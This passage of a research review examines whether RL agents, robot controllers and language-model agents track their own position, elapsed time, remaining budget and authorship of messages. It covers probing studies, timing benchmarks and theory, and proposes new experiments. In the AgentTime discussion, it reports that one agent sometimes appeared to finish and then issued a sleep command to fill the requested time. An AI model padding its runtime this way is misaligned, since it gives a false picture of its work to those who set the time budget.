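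Kabir and colleagues tested the memory on several tasks, including a maze in which the agent had to turn one way after a short interval and the other way after a long one. The intervals ranged from 30 to 48 steps at the shortest scale to 300 to 480 at the longest. Agents with the new memory learned at about the same speed at every scale, while LSTM agents' learning speed depended on the scale. Agents with an added layer that ignores where along the row the pattern falls were trained on a simple version of the task. They then performed perfectly, without further training, when the researchers made everything two or four times slower.

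LSTMs and simple recurrent networks with frozen random weights could not learn the maze in its three-dimensional form. The trainable LSTM failed there too, so random dynamics were not necessarily the obstacle, and the failure need not contradict Deverett and colleagues' result with a frozen LSTM.

Kabir and colleagues found time-cell-like units in all the networks they examined. Their own memory model had these units built in, and it was the only one in which units that peaked later were active for proportionally longer, as in the brain.

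### Timing in a simulated kitchen

Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues (2026) ran the most systematic recent test, using *Chronocooked*, a set of timing tasks in a small grid-world kitchen. The agent puts an onion in an oven whose timer it cannot see, waits for the soup to cook and delivers it. The team compared a network without memory, an LSTM and a CTRNN (a recurrent network whose units change gradually, as in some models of the brain), all trained from scratch.

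In the first task, the soup is ready after a fixed time between 4 and 24 steps, and trying the oven too early carries no penalty. Networks without memory tended to try it continuously from the start. Recurrent networks with 125 or 256 units usually waited, and waited longer when the cooking time was longer, which is evidence that they tracked elapsed time. A network that tries the oven at every step may still be able to track time, because doing so is an optimal strategy in this task.

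The second task makes timing necessary. The oven runs for either a short or a long time and then shows that it is ready. The agent must take the soup to one counter if the time was short and to another if it was long. The experimenters tried 14 pairs of durations and also tested the agents on durations in between:

| Network | Runs that learned to deliver soup | Of those, runs that passed the timing test |
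|---|---|---|
| No memory | 100% | 8.3% |
| LSTM, 8 units | 22.2% | 100% |
| LSTM, 125 units | 100% | 100% |
| LSTM, 256 units | 100% | 97.9% |
| CTRNN, 8 units | 16.7% | 100% |
| CTRNN, 125 units | 85.4% | 75.0% |
| CTRNN, 256 units | 97.9% | 93.8% |

The poor result without memory contrasts with the success of Deverett and colleagues' memoryless agent. The size of the world may be one reason. A gaze can move along a long path across a screen, but a kitchen of at most 15 cells has few distinct positions that an agent could use to track time.

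The recurrent agents had more trouble with harder tasks. In one, a signal on the oven indicated which of five cooking times applied, and the agent had to take the soup out at roughly the right moment. Within the training budget, 83% of CTRNN runs and 42% of LSTM runs reached the required score. In another, the agent had to time several ovens that started at different moments. It passed about 79% of the tests with two ovens but only about 25% with three, and it did worse with ovens that started by themselves than with the one it had started. Longer training might have improved these results.

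The agents' timing broadly resembled people's but differed in detail. For example, when the two learned durations were far apart, the agents began to answer "long" at shorter durations than people do. Pednekar and colleagues did not analyse the networks' activity, so they cannot say how the agents kept time. Their tasks also concern the oven's timer and do not measure whether an agent knows how close it is to the 200-step limit on each episode.

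### Is the clock a by-product of changing memory?

An outside observer can use any memory that fades at a regular rate as a clock. Suppose a unit's activity jumps to 1 when a light flashes and then falls by 10% at every step. After ten steps it is 0.9^10, or about 0.35, and a probe can recover the number of steps from that value. But the network may be using the unit only to remember that the light flashed. Decoding elapsed time is therefore weak evidence that an agent represents it, and the results from untrained networks show that this problem arises in practice. The title of Huang, Lin and Richards (2022), *Time cell encoding is decoupled from time perception*, states a similar conclusion.

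Success at a timing task is stronger evidence, because an agent that sorts cooking times correctly must carry information about duration in its memory or its position. Experimenters can find out which by controlling the agent's movements. If they hold its gaze still between the two flashes, an agent that uses its gaze as a clock should lose track of time, while one that counts internally should not. *Chronocooked* instead counts how many different sequences of actions an agent uses while it waits, and takes variety as a sign of internal timing. This is less conclusive, because an agent could use a different path as its clock from each starting position.

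The effects of removing units from the network are also hard to interpret. When Lin and colleagues disabled time cells and ramping cells, they found that these units contributed to performance largely by supporting the network's recurrent dynamics, whichever task the network had learned. Damaging those dynamics can impair an agent's memory of what it saw as well as its ability to track time.

A sharper test would change only the elapsed time encoded in the agent's state. In Deverett and colleagues' task, experimenters could record the LSTM's state 20 frames into the wait and insert it 10 frames into the wait on another trial with the same interval and gaze position. If the state works as a clock, the agent should look at the target about 10 frames early. Inserting a state from the same moment of another trial should change nothing. In a memory task that doesn't require timing, the same replacement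 should not affect the agent's choice, even though a probe would decode a later time.

Even a clock that passes this test may measure only an interval between events in the world. An agent that knows how much of its episode remains is closer to knowing its own situation, because the remaining time determines what it can still achieve. To test this, experimenters could train a recurrent agent in the queue of cars with episode limits of 20 or 40 steps, and signal the limit only at the start. At step 15, the agent has 5 steps left under the shorter limit and 25 under the longer one, although the elapsed time is the same. An agent that represents the remaining time should take similar risks at step 15 of 20 and step 35 of 40. Swapping the part of its memory that holds the limit between the two kinds of episode should immediately change the risks it takes.

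The agent could still treat that number as one more fact about the scene. To test whether the agent treats a countdown as its own, experimenters would need to add a second countdown to the screen, much as De Freitas and colleagues' screen showed identical figures. Only one countdown would end the agent's episode, and experimenters could switch which one it is. The agent would have to learn from experience which countdown is its own, then change its plans when that countdown runs low and ignore the other.

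## Self-location and timing in language-model agents

A language-model agent is a large language model that acts over many steps, for example by running commands, moving through a simulated world or controlling a robot. Much of its memory is text that stays in its context, including its instructions, its earlier actions and their results, and the network can reread this text at every step. A recurrent network has to carry its position or a step count in h_t, but a language-model agent can often look them up. This makes it hard to tell whether the agent has worked out where it is or how much time has passed, or has read it in the text.

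### A grid written into the prompt

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The model had to reach a goal on grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells. At each step, the prompt contained the whole grid as text, with one symbol per cell, and the model reasoned in words before choosing up, down, left or right. The instructions explained that the letter A marked the agent's cell, so the model didn't have to remember where it was or find out which symbol it controlled.

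The model made optimal moves 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or mirroring the grid made no significant difference. But when the grid contained a key and no door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs.

To find out what the network had extracted from the grid, the researchers recorded its activity at the last three tokens (pieces of text) of the prompt, just before the reasoning began. These tokens only mark where the user's message ends and the model's turn begins, so any information about the grid must have reached them from earlier tokens. A probe received this activity and the coordinates (x, y) of one cell, and classified the cell as agent, goal, wall, open space or padding outside the grid. Repeating this for every cell produced a decoded map.

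A non-linear probe was right about up to 75.7% of cells, a figure it reached on 11-by-11 grids, where a linear probe managed 39.1%. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the network encodes the map non-linearly. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because a linear probe with these inputs cannot draw most maps. It gives each cell type c the score

w_c·h + u_c x + v_c y + b_c

and picks the type with the highest score. For any given activity h, the cells that it assigns to one type always form a single convex patch. The wall around the edge of the grid is not a convex patch, since it encloses everything else. The linear probe would therefore fail even if h stored the map in a very simple form. A linear probe that predicts the agent's coordinates directly would be a fairer test.

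The non-linear probe also needs a better baseline. It receives each cell's coordinates, and the edge of the grid is always wall, so it could predict part of the map correctly with little information from the network. The researchers don't report results for an untrained network or for a probe that receives only the coordinates.

The probe correctly labelled the agent's true cell 72–100% of the time, depending on the size of the grid, but it also labelled neighbouring cells "agent". The cell it rated most likely was on average less than two steps from the true one, even on 15-by-15 grids. Always guessing the centre of a grid that size would miss by about 6.5 steps on average if the agent were equally likely to be anywhere inside the walls. The network evidently has a rough record of the agent's position. It recorded the goal about as well, since the probe correctly labelled 83–99% of goal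 cells, so these scores don't show that the network treats the agent's cell differently from any other important cell.

### Before and after reasoning

After the model had reasoned about its move, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from about 75% to 60%, but the best decoder's accuracy in predicting the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. Plans of five or more moves were easier to decode before reasoning, although even then the decoder got only 7.3% of five-move plans entirely right. Random guessing would get 0.1%, but this is a weak baseline because an agent crossing open floor often repeats the same move.

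Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the network's activity from representing the layout towards the next action. That fits the results, but the model may still be able to track its position, because the grid remains in the prompt and its reasoning may mention coordinates that it can read again.

The researchers also checked the agent's moves against the decoded map. On average, 82.5% of moves were optimal on that map, compared with about 87% on the true grid. Of the moves that were wrong on the true grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded one, which the researchers take as a sign that many errors come from an imprecise map. Some of that agreement is chance, because two of the four moves are optimal when the goal lies diagonally across open floor, so a wrong move will often be right on a map that has the goal in the wrong place. Testing the same moves on maps decoded from unrelated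 steps would show how often this happens.

### Replacing the agent's position

The researchers then tried to change the agent's action by patching, which means copying activity from one run into another. They paired 7-by-7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and required different moves. Patching a single layer never changed the action in 456 runs. Patching every layer at once changed it, but only at the grid tokens or at the token just before the action. In a control where both grids had the same best move, patching left the action unchanged all 144 times.

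The successful patches don't identify a record of the agent's position that the model uses to choose a move. Later tokens get their information about the grid from the activity at the grid's tokens, so replacing that activity in every layer is almost the same as giving the model the other prompt. The top layer's activity at the token just before the action directly determines the output, so replacing it replaces the answer. The failed patches don't rule out such a record, because the model could still read the original grid through the layers that the researchers hadn't patched. In Bush and colleagues' Sokoban network, by contrast, editing a few squares in one layer was enough to redirect the agent.

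In another version of the task, fog hid each cell until the agent came within three cells of it. GPT-OSS-20B retraced its steps needlessly, walked into walls and headed for dead ends it had already found. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a stronger model, made the same mistakes except for walking into walls. In their written reasoning, both models concentrated on the current position and hardly considered past moves. The researchers left probing this version for future work, so their decoded maps come only from a task in which the agent has nothing to remember.

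### Positions worked out from a written walk

*Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) trained networks with the architecture of GPT-2, an early language model, on written walks through 4-by-4 grids. Each walk alternated between cell names and compass directions. The names were arbitrary pairs of letters that changed from one walk to the next, so they gave no information about position, and a network could work out where a cell was only by adding up the moves, a process called path integration.

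One network learned to predict the next step of random walks 120 steps long. A linear probe of the eighth of its 12 layers could decode the cells' coordinates with an R² of about 0.93. The experimenters also erased the activity at all past direction words, starting at a chosen layer, and asked the network to complete a loop of 4 to 12 moves. It almost always failed when the erasure started in an early layer and always succeeded when it started at the eighth layer or later. By the eighth layer, the network had apparently combined the moves into a form that no longer depended on the direction words. This is good evidence that it uses the combined information, though the experimenters did not test whether shifting the encoded position would shift the predicted step accordingly.

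Other networks learned to write the shortest path between two cells after reading a walk through the grid. Plots of the main patterns in their activity showed no clean grid, and one network represented cells on opposite sides of the grid's horizontal midline almost identically. When the experimenters erased the direction words, these networks recovered only gradually from layer to layer. Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that networks tend to learn a map from exploratory data and route-specific shortcuts from goal-directed data.

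Their plots could miss a coordinate code that accounts for little of the overall activity. Besides being trained for a different purpose, the exploring network learned from every step of a long walk, while the others read shorter walks and learned only from the answers. Fang and Rajan's transformer is a counterexample to the general claim, because it was trained only to choose the best action but still developed linearly decodable coordinates in new grids.

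### Squares that are mine or yours

An older result concerns ownership instead of position. *Emergent World Representations* reported that only a non-linear probe could read the board well from its Othello network. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the network codes each occupied square as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of black or white, and that a linear probe works when it uses those labels.

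A black disc is "mine" when black is about to move and "yours" when white is. To recover its colour, a probe must combine the code with whose turn it is:

| | Black to move | White to move |
|---|---|---|
| Square coded "mine" | Black | White |
| Square coded "yours" | White | Black |

No weighted sum of the two facts produces this pattern, so a linear probe for colour fails even though the information is there.

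The network predicts the moves of both players, so "mine" refers to whoever moves next and changes sides after every ordinary turn. The network has learned a role, as Raileanu and colleagues' agents did, rather than a lasting identity, although the labels sound like a self-other distinction.

### Keeping track of a moving window

In *MNIST-PRO*, Toh, Majumder and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models on handwritten digits, which the models could see only through a 64-by-64-pixel window onto a 224-by-224 image. The window moves 32 pixels at a time. The harder version has two digits side by side. Each frame shows the window in its true position and is grey everywhere else, so the agent can see where it is now but has to remember where it has been.

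In one condition, the agent saw only the current view and its own earlier notes. In another, it also had to write down its coordinates, starting from [0, 0] and adding each move, so that two moves right and one down give [2, 1]. With notes alone, 45.1% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's moves in the two-digit version returned it to a place it had already visited. With coordinates, this fell to 13.6%, and its accuracy rose from 6% to 28%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy, however, fell from 20% to 14%. Some agents wrote that they were exploring a new region while moving back to one they had already visited.

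Toh and colleagues then had a program paste the views that an agent had collected into one picture, each in its correct place, and asked the same model to read it. Claude Opus 5's accuracy on two digits rose from 13% to 67% with no new views, so most of its errors had come from placing or interpreting the pieces rather than from failing to look. When Gemini 3.7 Flash could write code, it wrote such a program and reached 63%. Its record of where each view belonged was then in a file, where a probe of the network would not find it.

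### Reading a clock and doing without one

*Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) explains how a language model could in principle estimate time without a clock. If it has written n tokens at V tokens per second, n/V seconds have passed. Writing 3,000 tokens takes a minute at 50 tokens per second but 20 seconds at 150. This calculation requires the model's speed, which depends on the computers that run it. The model does not run between messages, so it cannot detect an hour of silence unless the next message contains a clue.

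Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, tested three agents on 222 tasks, including exam questions, programming and research. Claude Fable 5.1 ran in Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra ran in OpenAI's Codex. These programs let a model act through tools, and every agent could consult a clock. The experimenters asked the agents to work for a set time, to forecast how long a task would take them and, on 23 of the tasks, to say afterwards how long it had taken:

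| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended within 5% of the requested time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Increase in running time when the request was 16 times longer | 1.9 times | 5.0 times | 12.1 times |
| Typical error in forecasts | Factor of 2.6 | Factor of 3.8 | Factor of 2.9 |
| Typical error afterwards, with time cues removed | Factor of about 2.6 | Factor of 5.4 | Factor of about 2.6 |

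The result in the last row depends on what the agents could read. When the record of the run was intact, Sol's estimates of elapsed time were typically off by only 7%, because the record contained timestamps and command durations. Many agents searched the record for clock readings. The large errors appeared when the experimenters removed these cues.

However, the experiment also removed the model's reasoning, which may be most of the work on an exam question. Without the exam questions, the errors were smaller, at factors of 1.4 for Astra, 1.7 for Sol and 2.0 for Fable. The agents can thus make a rough estimate from what remains, perhaps from the number of visible events, which correlated strongly with running time in an earlier test in Claude Code (r = 0.91). The experiment shows that the agents rely on written evidence, but it can't show whether they also have an internal sense of duration.

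Astra seems to meet deadlines mainly by checking the clock, so its good timing doesn't mean that it knew how long the work would take. Its forecasts were much less accurate than its timing, and in 14 of the 158 runs that the researchers could classify, it appeared to finish and then issued a sleep command.

Agents also have trouble accounting for the time that passes between messages. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) gave 18 models conversations in which they had to decide whether to call a tool again or rely on an earlier result. A weather report, for example, may still be good after a minute but not after a day. The models often failed to account for the elapsed time, and Ofengenden and Andriushchenko note that such failures persist even when agents receive timestamps. *ChronoState* (2026) instead supplies elapsed time to a frozen language model as a number outside the visible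 text.

### How much of the budget is left

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can predict how much more of a resource they will use during a task. They recorded complete runs by five language models on Sokoban puzzles, search questions, software repairs and a simulated warehouse. They then replayed the first part of each run to the same model, told it how much it had used so far, and asked it to give a range for how much more it would use or say that the task was impossible. The resources were tokens in the first three environments, and money, time and storage space in the warehouse.

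Underestimates outnumbered overestimates in all 20 combinations of model and environment. On runs that eventually failed, the models still classified the task as feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Task performance correlated only weakly with the accuracy of resource estimates (r ≈ 0.35). Training a small model on the Sokoban puzzles raised its accuracy at judging feasibility from 25.5% to about 90%, but even after further training, its estimated ranges contained the actual resource use only 47% of the time.

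These underestimates seem to conflict with *AgentTime*, where most forecasts were too high, but the same model could make both errors. For example, a model might expect to write 10,000 tokens at 20 per second, which would take 500 seconds, but actually write 20,000 at 100 per second, which would take 200. It would have underestimated the tokens by half and overestimated the time by a factor of 2.5. The two studies used different models and tasks, so this is only one possible explanation.

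The prompts in *BAGEN* state the amount already used, so the experiment tests forecasting rather than counting. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) likewise describes a training prompt stating that the agent will receive an updated count of its remaining tokens after every step. There seems to be no solid evidence yet on whether a language-model agent keeps an internal count of its steps or tokens when nobody supplies one. Decoding such a count from the agent's internal state would not settle this question, because the length of the context already indicates roughly how far a run has gone.

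### Language models that control robots

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. According to the survey *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), many of them also receive readings of the robot's joints through a small input network. *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (2026) compares several ways of supplying such readings. The 16 numbers it uses as input include the pose of the robot's gripper and the position and heading of its base in the room, so the model does not need to infer the robot's location.

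Decoding joint angles from a model that receives them as input would show little, as with the coordinates that the blind agents received. No solid probe study of joint state in these models seems to exist. An informative one would withhold the joint readings, so that the network had to infer the robot's posture from images and its own past actions.

Evidence that a multimodal model can identify the robot it runs on is also limited. In *Sensorimotor Self-Recognition in Multimodal Large Language Model-Driven Robots* (2025), a wheeled robot explored for three and a half minutes while a model received its sensor data and the model's own earlier answers. The model had to identify what kind of entity it was, its size, how it moved and what surrounded it. Its answers about its identity averaged 3.27 out of 5. It identified itself as a mobile robot but did not name the exact product, which was required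 for full marks.

Much of this may have been easy to infer from the data. One of the model's answers mentions proximity sensors for avoiding obstacles, and someone who read the same data in a log could also conclude that it came from a mobile robot. A stricter test would add a second robot and switch control between the two without warning, as De Freitas and colleagues did with identical figures. Chen, Gao and colleagues came closer to such a test with a matching task, in which the vision-language models they tried did poorly at linking joint angles to one of two identical robots.

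## Do results from robots and game agents predict self-representation in language models?

Direct evidence about language-model agents is thin, so it would help if results from simpler agents told us what to expect. The argument that they do has three premises:

1. An agent that sees only part of its environment must keep track of some facts about itself to act well.
2. Training builds whatever record the task requires.
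3. Language-model agents now work on long tasks that they see only in part.

If all three hold, these agents should learn to represent things like how far along a task is, what their tools do and what they are allowed to change.

### How strong the premises are

*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) supports a general form of the first premise. It calls memory a theoretical necessity when the current observation is not enough. But that memory has to include facts about the agent only when they are hidden and affect which action is best. A coding agent, for example, needs to track whether it has already run the tests, but not its position in space.

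The third premise is easy to accept. A coding agent sees only the files it opens, and it can't observe what its user wants. *Belief Memory* (2026) cites several recent studies that treat language-model agents as acting under partial observability.

The second premise is the weakest. The ForageWorld agents did better in large arenas when an extra loss taught them their position, but their position could not be decoded when they were trained on reward alone. *From Prediction to Self* (2026) describes a similar gap in very small networks. They learned to compensate for their own actions when predicting what would happen next, but a probe had only a 12.3% success rate at detecting that a network had recently acted, which is close to chance. The paper attributes this to the lack of a channel that writes actions back into the network's state, and predicts the same gap in any system without one.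 A language-model agent has such a channel, because the text it writes returns to it as input. This makes a record of its own actions possible, but training may not produce one.

### A theorem about general agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment responds to actions. They assume an environment with finitely many states, fixed rules and a route from every state to every other. They also assume that the agent observes the state fully and follows a deterministic policy. Each goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals or a choice between such sequences, and the agent achieves it with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability.

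The proof extracts the rules by offering the agent bets. Suppose a door opens on 70% of pushes. The agent can turn left first, and then succeeds if the door opens at most k times in ten pushes, or turn right first, and then succeeds if it opens more than k times. An optimal agent turns right for every k up to 6 and left from 7 upwards. An outsider who knows nothing about the door can watch these first turns and estimate the probability as 7/10. For any transition with probability P, the error of the estimate is at most

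√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With P = 0.7, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most about 0.07. Richens and colleagues also prove that no such extraction works for agents that optimize only for the next step. In experiments with 20-state environments, their method recovered the rules with low average error even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

The extracted model gives the probability of each next state for each state and action. It does not mark which part of the state is the agent, and neither does a model of Freeway that predicts the chicken's moves. The agent receives the full state at every step, so it never has to work out where it is. The theorem establishes something like decodability, because an outsider recovers the model from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues state that the theorem does not show how the agent uses the model, or whether it uses the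 model to plan.

Language-model agents usually sample their actions and see little of their environment, so two of the assumptions don't fit them. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both, provided that δ is below one half. The proof relies on an agent that, to win a bet about the door, chooses its first turn and then moves at random, ignoring its observations, until it has pushed the door often enough. This agent has to know how often the door opens, but it doesn't need to know whether it is standing in front of the door.

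Cifuentes points out that such an agent can reach a goal without detecting that it has. The result also fails if the goals concern what the agent observes rather than the true state, and it might fail if delay were penalised. So the extension covers partial observability but does not support the premise that agents must keep track of themselves.

Two related works come closer to the question of a self. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, show that an observer can interpret any agent that succeeds at a regulation task as having and updating beliefs. Those beliefs may be trivial, and they concern the agent's environment even when the agent is regulating its own internal state. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) makes the much stronger claim that a sufficiently general model must include the system itself because the system is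 part of the world. This follows only if "sufficiently general" already means that the model covers the agent's own memory and future choices. Richens and colleagues' agents need no such model, because predicting what an action will do is a different problem from predicting which action one will take. Baltieri and colleagues draw this distinction between environment models and agent models.

### Reasons to doubt the transfer

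A language-model agent can reread its past, so it has less need to store a summary. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* lists token histories alongside recurrent state as ways to provide memory. The objection is right that nothing forces these agents to develop a compact record like h_t. But an agent with a log of 200 moves still has to calculate where they lead. Baumgartner and colleagues' networks combined the moves into a position by their eighth layer, even though the whole walk remained in the input. An agent may do such a calculation only when it needs the answer, so researchers should look for the result when the agent is making a decision.

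According to *Belief Memory*, existing memory systems store conclusions as settled facts even when the evidence was partial. If an agent writes "I am in the test environment" after seeing one ambiguous file name, the note it reads later will not record its doubt. An internal belief could in principle preserve that doubt.

The grid-navigation probes don't establish how much an agent stores. Arghal and colleagues chose fully visible grids partly so that the agent wouldn't need to maintain beliefs about hidden states, but the argument for transfer relies on that need.

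Another objection is that a language model has no fixed body and no private motor signal. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, note that nearly all animals tag the sensory effects of their own actions with an internal signal called corollary discharge. This signal lets a singing cricket suppress its response to its own chirps. A language model receives its own text as tokens, in the same form as text written by others.

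The format of a conversation is a partial substitute, because the program that runs the model labels each message with its source in a header. A changing set of tools may even help the findings about body models transfer, since robots trained with many bodies are the ones that may have to infer their current body. But a language-model agent usually receives a written list of its tools, so it needs to infer only what the list omits or gets wrong.

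Language models also learn to talk about selves before they act. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, argue that humans attach language to world models they have already acquired by acting. Most current systems instead start with data that people selected and act only later, usually for a much shorter time.

The simplest example Pezzulo and colleagues give is the worm *C. elegans*, which has fewer than 400 neurons. When researchers immobilised a worm, its neural activity still passed through distinct patterns for moving forward, reversing and turning. Pezzulo and colleagues interpret this as a minimal model of the worm's own movements, without a rich model of its surroundings. A language model, by contrast, is trained on a vast number of first-person sentences before it takes any action. When a language model agent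 writes "I have used half my steps", it may just be continuing a familiar kind of text. This is a strong reason to distrust self-reports, but not to distrust evidence from probes and edits.

The last difference is that many copies of a language model can run at once with the same weights, so it is unclear whether "I" refers to the weights, the copy or the conversation. This ambiguity matters less for the argument here than it seems, because steps used, files changed and tools available are facts about one run, and each run has its own context. Copies of a game-playing policy can also run in parallel, each with its own recurrent state. But the shared weights contain no information about which run a copy is in.

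### Having coordinates and treating them as one's own

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had already believed that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and straightened the sack only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". The belief "John Perry is making a mess" would not explain why he stopped unless he also believed that he was John Perry.

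In another version, he sees his reflection in a mirror and mistakes it for someone else. He correctly believes that the person he sees is making a mess, but he speeds up to catch him. A robot that tracked its own reflection as another robot would make the same mistake.

Perry uses the term "locating beliefs" for beliefs about where one is, when it is and who one is. Two lost campers could agree on every sentence in their guidebook and still disagree about which lake is in front of them. Copies of a language model are in a similar position, because their weights hold the same general knowledge and each copy can learn where it is only from its context.

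In the same year, David Lewis imagined two gods who each know every fact about their world except which god they are. He concluded that to hold a belief of this kind is to ascribe a property to oneself. A language-model agent could be in a similar position if it had a complete log of a task that several agents carried out, but no indication of which entries were its own.

Perry's solution separates what a person believes from the state they are in when they believe it. Everyone who is ready to say "I am making a mess" is in a state that tends to make them check their own cart, though each has a belief about a different person. Because this state typically affects action in the same way, experimenters can look for something like it in a network. A game agent has to take Perry's further step of working out which one is itself only when there are several candidates, as on De Freitas and colleagues'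 screen of identical figures.

Ruth Millikan disputes the link between "I" and action in *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990). She argues that the relations to the world that guide action are not, in general, the relations that words like "I" and "that" have to the things they refer to. To grasp a cup, for instance, a robot needs the cup's distance and direction from its hand, but no symbol for itself. On this view, egocentric coordinates can explain much of the behavior that Perry explains with locating beliefs. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, Perry (2022) still maintains that there are essential indexicals in the sense he meant. Both positions allow for the case relevant here, in which an agent has accurate information about several bodies and must find out which one its actions move.

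According to Thomas Metzinger's self-model theory, a system has the experience of being someone when it has a model of itself that it can't recognise as a model. The robots that learned their own shapes have self-models in the ordinary sense, but tests of how accurately they reach for a target provide no evidence about whether they can recognise those models as models.

### How language models mark their own messages

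Li and colleagues tested directly whether a language model distinguishes its own part of a conversation. They placed the same short text in a message from the assistant (the model's own role), the user or the system, which supplies general instructions. They then measured the distances D between the network's states for the three versions. The ratio

R = D_US / ((D_AU + D_AS) / 2)

is small when the user and system versions lie close together and the assistant version stands apart. If the two external versions are 2 units apart and each is 8 units from the assistant version, R is 0.25. Li and colleagues counted a model as marking its own messages if, at some layer beyond the first third, the assistant version was the one that stood apart for at least 80% of new texts.

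Of 25 open-weight models, 13 had such a mark. Seven of those 13 could identify their own messages, and none of the 12 models without the mark could. For example, when asked who wrote a message, Qwen3.8-27B gave "you" a probability of 0.77 for its own messages and at most 0.07 for the others. If marking and recognition were unrelated, the probability of all seven being among the 13 would be about 0.004, although closely related models are not independent cases.

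The researchers then edited the mark in six of these models, one of them both with and without reasoning. At each layer, they found the eight directions along which the assistant and user versions of a message differed most, and replaced the assistant version's values along them with the user version's. The models then claimed the message as theirs, by answering "you", at most 7% of the time. The reverse edit made them claim user messages more often, but the size of the effect varied widely. Under both edits, the models still correctly answered at least 93% of questions about a number in the message or an unrelated multiplication, so the edits had not simply damaged them.

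In a further test, the writer of a message said they had chosen a secret number. The model had to reply "Go ahead" if it had written the message and guess the number if the user had. Four of the six models could play well enough to test, and editing the mark shifted their choice of role in the predicted direction. This is good evidence that the models use the mark, since nobody asked them who wrote the message.

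But "own" here means only that a message carries the assistant's header, since the models treated texts the researchers had written as their own. The distinction therefore starts from a label in the input, as it does for many agents that train together. Formatting can also have a large effect. Qwen3.8-27B's template adds an empty reasoning block to assistant messages. When the model answered without reasoning, removing that block lowered the probability of "you" from 0.79 to 0.10. Other models had the mark without any such formatting, so the block doesn't explain the whole result.

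The study also offers evidence about whether training builds such a mark, since Qwen3.8-27B has it and two earlier Qwen models with the same architecture do not. Li and colleagues conjecture that it forms when reinforcement learning rewards an agent for keeping its own records apart from everything else in its context. Comparing a model before and after that training would test the conjecture. If it is right, language models would show the kind of emergence that the argument for transfer predicts.

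### Is this the same kind of self-knowledge?

The blind agents had coordinates and a record of the house, but they didn't need to mark the path as their own. Li and colleagues' models have something like this mark, but it is attached to messages and carries no information about position, tools or time.

Other studies of language models concern different facts. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices, using examples that didn't describe the behaviour, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. This is knowledge of a disposition, which is stored in the weights and shared by every copy. In Perry's terms, it is more like a sentence in the guidebook than a belief about which lake one is standing beside.

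Lindsey's experiments of the same year are closer in method to the agent research, because the model has to report something that changes from moment to moment and that the experimenter controls. He inserted the activity pattern for a concept into a model and asked it whether it noticed anything unusual. The best models sometimes detected and named the concept, though most attempts failed. But the inserted pattern is part of the network's current activity, and a model could report it without knowing how many steps it has taken or which tools it has. Success on either kind of test is therefore weak evidence about self-location.

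### Tests that would separate the views

Four changes to an agent's situation would help to show whether it keeps an internal record of itself or works from the text each time:

| Change | If the agent keeps an internal record | If the agent relies on rereading | Nearest experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the step count and pad messages at random, so that length does not reveal it | A probe decodes the steps used, and raising the decoded number makes the agent finish sooner | The agent must count the entries again, and editing the decoded number has no such effect | *AgentTime* removed time cues and estimates got worse, but it tested only behaviour |
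| Swap what two tools do but keep their names | A probe decodes the new assignment after a few surprising results, and reversing it makes the agent pick the wrong tool | Blocking access to the surprising results brings back the old choices | OpenAI's robot hand partly recovered after a joint failed, but no probe looked for the joint |
| Withdraw a permission, with one refusal as the only sign | A probe decodes the lost permission, and editing it makes the agent try again | The agent tries again once it can no longer read the refusal | *BAGEN*'s models often judged failing tasks feasible, but the limits were on resources |
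| Add a copy that writes in the same style | A probe identifies which actions are the agent's own, and editing this changes which plan it continues | Ownership follows the labels in the text, and shuffling them confuses the agent | Li and colleagues moved ownership by editing the mark, but without a second copy |

Every experiment in the last column differs from the proposed test, either because it changed something similar instead or because it measured behaviour without looking inside the network.

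The two views are harder to separate in a transformer than in a recurrent network, because activity at earlier tokens stays available. Experimenters can use the method that Baumgartner and colleagues applied to written walks. In the tool test, they would let the agent read the surprising results and continue for a while, then block its access to those results. If the agent still chooses the right tool, the activity at some later token must encode the conclusion. The experimenters would also have to check that the agent had not written the conclusion down, since its notes would then explain its success.

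As a control, half the runs of the permission test should use a log that shows the same refusal happening to another agent. An agent that stops writing files in both cases has learned that writing fails, but not whose permission is missing.

The copy test is the closest to Perry's supermarket example. The log would contain two streams of actions under neutral labels, only one of which would respond to what the agent does. Experimenters could switch the streams without warning and see whether the agent notices from the results. If they instead gave the copy's messages the assistant's header, the models that recognised their own messages in Li and colleagues' study would probably identify the copy's messages as their own too, because they had already done so with text that the researchers wrote.
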